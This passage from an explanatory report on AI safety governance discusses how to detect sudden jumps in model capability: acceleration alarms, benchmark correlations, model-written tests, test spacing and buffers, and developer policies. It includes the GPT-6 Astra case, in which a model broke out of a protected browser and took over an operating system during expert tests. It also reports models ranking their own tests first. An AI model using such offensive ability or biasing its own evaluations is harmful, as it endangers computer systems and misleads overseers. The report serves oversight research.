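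The researchers first tried the program on synthetic data, where they knew when progress had sped up. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. A fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one.

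The program also gave many false alarms. In synthetic data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If there were a 10% chance that a real speed-up was under way, and the program always detected real ones, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

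On real data, the program estimated the April 2024 speed-up at a factor of 1.95. With the threshold set at two, the alarm would have missed this real and important change of pace. A lower threshold would have caught it but would also cause more false alarms.

A delay of two to three months is long when companies release models weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so if progress had sped up with the first model, researchers might not have detected it until the second was already on sale. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially as the index rises. Horizons that normally double every four months would grow by a factor of 2.8, rather than 1.7, during a three-month delay if progress doubled in speed.

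A deeper objection to measuring speed this way is that the size of a unit on the index depends on the statistical model's assumptions, so whether progress has "doubled in speed" depends partly on them too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. An alarm based on the index is most useful when other measures, such as time horizons, show a change at about the same time.

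### Benchmarks that stop moving together

Wang proposes watching for shifts in the correlations between benchmarks. These could reveal that one benchmark is no longer a good proxy for another, even if the average score stays on trend. For example, a new model might be unusually good at mathematics and unusually bad at recalling facts. Its average would look normal, but anyone who used its factual knowledge to estimate its mathematical ability would badly underestimate it.

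Such a shift should stand out because models usually rank similarly across benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this correlation comes from comparing models released years apart, since later models are better at almost everything.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for shifts of this kind in past models. The study used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share of the variation that this combination accounts for is:

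share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With four benchmarks, the share is 92.5% if r is 0.9 and 55% if r is 0.4. Krakauer calculated it for MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and the competition problems in MATH:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
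| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The share fell furthest when reasoning models arrived, as Wang would hope. But the last period includes only four models, so a measured correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer acknowledges that there are too few data to confirm a second factor.

The result also depends on how the monitoring is done. Krakauer added models one at a time and recalculated the share from all the models so far. The share never fell below 90% and ended at 93.3%. Someone watching it would have had no reason to worry, because the older models dominated the calculation.

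Correlations between benchmarks can also shift for reasons other than a new kind of model. When models score close to a benchmark's maximum, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, so correlations fall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that several benchmarks use the same language model as a judge, which could make their scores move together. Changing the judge could then change the correlations. Companies also specialise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a small second component, of borderline statistical significance, that seemed to combine strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics. Adding several Claude models to the data could therefore shift the correlations in a way that looks like a change in AI as a whole.

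Testers would need scores from many new models to detect a change in the correlation between two benchmarks. If the correlation dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, they would need about 14 new models with scores on both benchmarks for an even chance of a statistically significant result. Correlations are therefore better suited to explaining a change afterwards than to giving early warning of one. For a quicker signal, testers could check whether each new model's scores fit the pattern of earlier ones, although a single model that doesn't fit might just be specialised.

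### Tests that models write for other models

None of these methods helps if no item covers the new behaviour. One possible answer is to have models write far more tests than people could. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a system in which one model, the "scientist", tests another, the "subject". It repeats four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks found so far.
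2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes the code to run and score it.
3. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records consistent successes and failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but not the third. In another, it solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, so the system had not run out of new tasks.

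The automatic scoring agreed fairly well with human judgement, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). It passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and it agreed less with people on very difficult tasks. That is a serious weakness for early warning, because a new ability is likely to show first on difficult tasks. The experiments also covered only single text replies, not long tasks that use tools.

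A test written by a model may miss whatever that model overlooks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 tested GPT-4o, it found 2,873 new tasks, many of them more creative or interdisciplinary than the ones GPT-4o had written for itself. GPT-4o had missed whole areas of its own behaviour, so Lu and colleagues suggest using several models to write the tests.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's own test favours it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation and scored the results, using languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. Averaged over four languages, every model ranked itself first. Claude's average rank among the three was 1.12 on its own test, but 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's. The bias was smaller when a separate program scored the translations, so testers should at least avoid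 using the same model to write and score a test. More varied texts also reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of bias in mathematics and language understanding. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, and style and choice of subject explained the rest. A model that makes a mistake while writing an answer key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and so gets a point for it.

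Yuan and colleagues then combined several models, which rephrased each other's questions, checked each other's answers and contributed to a joint test. On average, this raised the correlation with good human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833. So combining models removes much of the bias peculiar to one model, but it can't remove a blind spot they all share, and current models have learned from much of the same text. None of the three studies tested whether older models can discover an ability that first appears in a stronger successor, which is what Wang's argument requires.

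### Which remedy suits which failure?

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit and many attempts | Scores at the floor | Too expensive for long tasks |
| Finetuning a current model | Scores at the floor | Needs worked examples and looks only a short way ahead |
| Tests on checkpoints | Long gaps between tested models | Can miss the effects of later post-training and tools |
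| Internal progress measures | Skills that form before any score moves | Researchers must already know how the skill works |
| Harder and longer tasks | Scores at the ceiling | High cost, slow to build, and soon out of date |
| Measuring the cost of success | Scores at the ceiling | Requires realistic tests, which are harder to run safely |
| Combined index | Floors and ceilings of single benchmarks | Many false alarms, a delay of months, and little sensitivity to one ability |
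| Watching correlations | Proxies that stop tracking their target | Needs more new models than testers are likely to have in time |
| Model-written tests | Behaviour that no item covers | Wrong answer keys and blind spots that the authors share |

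## How should decisions be made when the forecast may be wrong?

None of these remedies is certain to give warning, so developers and regulators have to act without a reliable forecast. They must decide how often to test, how early to raise the alarm, and which work to pause while they investigate. Those decisions depend partly on how likely a sudden jump is.

### Sudden breaks in other technologies

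Past technologies offer a rough guide to sudden jumps. The research project AI Impacts looked for cases of abrupt progress and measured each one in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention added 120 units at once, that would be a break of 120 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the project examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that brought between ten and a hundred years. The project's main page (AI Impacts, 2015, last updated in 2021) gives a total of 53 smaller or less certain breaks.

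Ten events in 37 trends doesn't mean that the next AI model has a 27% chance of a large jump, because a trend can cover many years and the chance in any one year is much lower. If every trend covered a century, ten events would be one for every 370 years of records. The project was also searching for abrupt progress, so its trends may contain more large jumps than most.

But a break far too small for this list can still matter a great deal to AI safety. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress at once would multiply it by about a billion, and one year of progress at once would multiply it by eight. Even the smaller jump could easily take a model past a safety threshold between two tests. The historical record gives reason to doubt that enormous breaks are common, but it provides little evidence about jumps of a year or two.

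### What Christiano and Yudkowsky imply for testing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI performance to improve fairly continuously and predictably. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sharper break around when AI reaches human-level general ability. Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

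If Christiano is right, a dangerous ability should usually appear first in a weak form. Testers can then look for partial success in current models, follow the trend, and act while models are still some way below the dangerous level. If Yudkowsky is right, testers may find nothing unusual in models just short of a sudden jump, however often they test. A developer would then need strong safeguards before training the next model, since a bad test result might come too late.

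Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about where surprises come from. Yudkowsky points to start-ups that succeed where large companies fail. Christiano replies that few start-ups have made rapid, unpredictable progress towards a particular technological goal, and that they account for a very small share of progress overall. The disagreement matters because testing rules that cover only the largest developers would miss a breakthrough at a small one.

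Christiano predicts that AI performance will improve continuously, but he says this doesn't mean AI is safe or even that the risk will emerge gradually. Hacking skill, for example, could rise smoothly until ordinary defences fail.

Even without a sudden jump in capabilities, developers can finish safeguards too late if their forecasts use an outdated rate of progress. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI earlier estimated, a developer would have to start work when models could complete tasks about a third as long as the dangerous ones. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, the developer would have to start when models could complete tasks about a sixth as long as the dangerous ones.

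### How far apart can tests be?

Suppose that success on a dangerous task rises from 5% to 50% while training compute triples, and that it follows an S-shaped curve. This table compares a developer who tests at every 1.5-fold increase in compute with one who tests at every fourfold increase. Both happen to test just as the rise begins:

| Compute (start of the rise = 1) | Success rate | Tests 1.5-fold apart | Tests fourfold apart |
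|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Test | Test |
| 1.5 | 13% | Test | |
| 2.25 | 32% | Test | |
| 3.4 | 58% | Test | |
| 4 | 68% | | Test |

The developer with the wider spacing sees 5% and then 68%, and has no chance to act in between. In general, if the rise takes a w-fold increase in compute and tests come at every s-fold increase, the number of tests certain to fall within the rise is:

ln(w) / ln(s), rounded down

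For a threefold rise, this gives at least two tests at 1.5-fold spacing, at least one at twofold and possibly none at fourfold. If the tests fall at random points, fourfold spacing misses the rise about 21% of the time.

A test during the rise can still fail to detect it. If testers make ten attempts at the task when the true success rate is 13%, they will see no successes about 23% of the time. If they make another ten attempts at the next test, when the rate is 32%, the chance of seeing no successes in either test is about 0.5%. This is a good reason to run at least two tests during the rise. Closer spacing requires more tests. Over a hundredfold increase in compute, 1.5-fold spacing takes about eleven tests, compared with about three for fourfold spacing.

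Nobody knows w for an ability that hasn't appeared yet. Spacing tests by compute also doesn't account for gains from a new harness or a new kind of post-training. Some companies therefore use "effective compute", which counts a better training method as if it were extra compute. But the same method can be equivalent to very different amounts of compute on different tasks, so a developer also needs to test at regular intervals and after any large change of method.

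Developers can protect themselves between tests with a safety buffer, by raising the alarm at a level of ability well below the dangerous one. If they test at every fourfold increase in compute, and a model at the alarm level would need six times as much compute to become dangerous, they will test again before it does. A threefold buffer would be too small. This works only if developers can estimate how much compute separates the two levels, and a sudden jump would make that estimate wrong.

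### Anthropic's intervals and its sixfold buffer

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not release it or train more powerful ones until particular safeguards were in place. Anthropic said at the time that it tested for these abilities at regular intervals as training compute increased. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, first suggested such policies. They suit his view of progress better than Yudkowsky's because they depend on tests for warning.

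The first policy also set a three-month interval between tests and a sixfold buffer. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that the delay had made them better. It extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush to bring out what a model can do. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering.

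A longer interval between tests can be reasonable, because a careful test is more useful than a hurried one that underestimates the model. But capabilities also advance further during a longer interval, and the amount grows as progress speeds up.

A more serious problem with the buffer was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that a sixfold margin existed. It said it had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Later research hasn't solved this problem, as even Snell and colleagues' finetuning method could predict only about a factor of four ahead.

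Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The buffer therefore relies on smooth progress, even though it should protect against that assumption being wrong. A rough buffer is good enough while progress is smooth, but if that changed, the developer would need an accurate one and would have no way to calculate it.

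The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is no longer built around preset safety levels. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model that adds significant risk.

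Replacing fixed tests with written arguments makes sense if tests go out of date as quickly as recent ones have. In a written argument, a developer can account for a new harness or a surprising result that a test designed a year earlier would not cover. But this makes it harder for outsiders to hold the developer to its policy. If a policy names a test and a score, anyone can see whether a model has reached that score. Deciding whether an argument is strong enough takes judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may judge this very differently.

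Anthropic had already faced this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. It decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat a doubtful case when the extra precaution takes little effort.

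The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It reasons that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. In an April update, the company made explicit that it remains free to pause anyway. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4.

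### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the smallest compute interval between tests of the company policies discussed here. OpenAI would test before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. In the example above, testing at each doubling guarantees one test during the rise. The breakthrough rule also covers changes that a compute interval could miss, but only if someone recognises the breakthrough.

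Under the same document, OpenAI would strengthen its security if a model reached "high" risk or if the company forecast that it would, because many safeguards take time to put in place. If OpenAI forecast "critical" risk, the highest level, it committed to having enough safeguards ready by the time the model reached that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this scheme. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as major new agents and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, but the rules no longer include a twofold interval for testing. Relying on forecasts avoids unnecessary tests when the forecasts are good, but when a forecast misses a jump, OpenAI also skips the test that would have revealed the mistake.

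In other respects, the newer framework makes more allowance for error. OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompting or tools may bring out more. It starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

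The definition of Critical in hacking changed too. In 2023 a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it had to do this in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. Under both versions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Testing a model against all software would have been almost impossible, so evaluators have a better chance of recognising when a model meets the narrower definition.

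The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new framework clearly better but underspecified. It objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, which makes the framework a weak commitment. This matters most for sudden jumps. A company with an unexpectedly capable model and a release date has to decide quickly whether its safeguards are good enough, and if the framework sets no standard of proof, whoever makes the decision also chooses the standard.

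### Forecasts and margins in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Companies that sign the Code commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the Code defines as one that goes beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). They sort the risks from their models into tiers and compare their test results with those tiers.

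METR (2025) has written an example framework for companies that follow the Code. In one section, a company would estimate when its models will reach higher tiers. With a written date, people could later check whether a change was unforeseen. Outsiders could also see how much time the company thinks it has to build its next safeguards.

METR's examples add a safety margin for uncertainty in the measurements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, reports that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This safety margin is a rule about the burden of proof rather than a fixed distance in score or compute.

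This kind of margin has an advantage over Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, because nobody has to calculate how far away the danger is. It can still fail if a company wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, for example because its tests don't cover the relevant ability or a poor harness limits the model's performance.

### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

Ten weeks later OpenAI had to apply this reasoning to GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It had come to this conclusion the night before, from test results of the previous few days and the judgement of experts. What followed is unusually well documented:

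| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Still assessing | Restarted the large run under new security rules |
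| 1 September | Critical | Limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers |

The two-week pause was partly a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. We therefore can't tell from this record how much OpenAI would have stopped because of the doubts about Astra alone.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

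OpenAI introduced the stricter controls because it had doubts, and those doubts turned out to be justified. Had it waited for all this evidence, the controls would have come up to 25 days later, and people inside the company would have been training and testing a model with Critical abilities under weaker security in the meantime.

But the warning came from tests on Astra itself, not from a forecast made before it existed. The public record doesn't show how long Astra had had these abilities when OpenAI found them. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in hacking only in February, so it had about half a year to prepare for the next level. In 2025 it said it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described an update as something the company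 would do in future.

It is also hard to judge whether OpenAI kept to its rule about stopping development. Some Astra training continued because it met the new security requirements, while a significant number of other tasks stayed on hold. This fits the rule if the new requirements were strict enough for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided that it had met them within a few weeks.

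### The cost of a false alarm

Responding to an alarm takes substantial resources even when the alarm is justified. OpenAI said that its stricter security had caused great cost and delay in its research, and that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

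The safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run by software through OpenAI's programming interface stops. Some of the people affected will be defenders trying to find flaws before attackers do, so keeping the safeguards in place too long can make computer systems less safe.

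A late alarm can do much more harm than a false one, and some of the damage is permanent. If thieves copy a model before its developer improves security, the developer can't take the copy back. An unnecessary pause wastes time and money, but the work can resume.

These costs can be weighed with a simple rule from decision theory, which is to take a precaution when:

p · r · H > C

A precaution is worth its cost if p × r × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the expected harm if it has and nobody acts, r is the share of that harm that the precaution prevents, and C is the precaution's cost. Suppose H is $10 billion. Extra monitoring costs $50 million and prevents half the harm, and delaying the release costs another $500 million and prevents the other half. Monitoring is worth its cost if p is above 1%, and the delay is worth its cost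 if p is above 10%. A developer who thinks p is 5% should therefore add the monitoring but not delay the release.

The numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate H well. Still, the rule explains why a graded response is better than a single alarm that stops everything. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 3% or of 60%, which call for different precautions under the rule. A published probability would let outsiders judge the response, and after several such announcements they could check how often the company had been right.

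A company that paused for every alarm from an error-prone method like Ho and colleagues' would often pause unnecessarily and soon face pressure to ignore the alarms. When there is time, it should first take steps that take little effort, such as repeating a test with more attempts or testing the latest checkpoint. If a model may already be able to break into well-protected systems, it is safer to restrict access first and run the extra tests afterwards.

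Another reason not to leave the choice entirely to developers is that, in the example, the company pays the whole cost of a delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, monitoring is worthwhile for it only when p is above 10%, and a delay would not be worthwhile even if the model were certain to be dangerous. Companies sometimes delay models at their own expense, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a rule that outsiders can enforce would not depend on their willingness.

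Competition can also weaken precautions. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall. But if one developer detects a danger too late, another can still end up weakening its precautions, even if its own tests gave warning in time.
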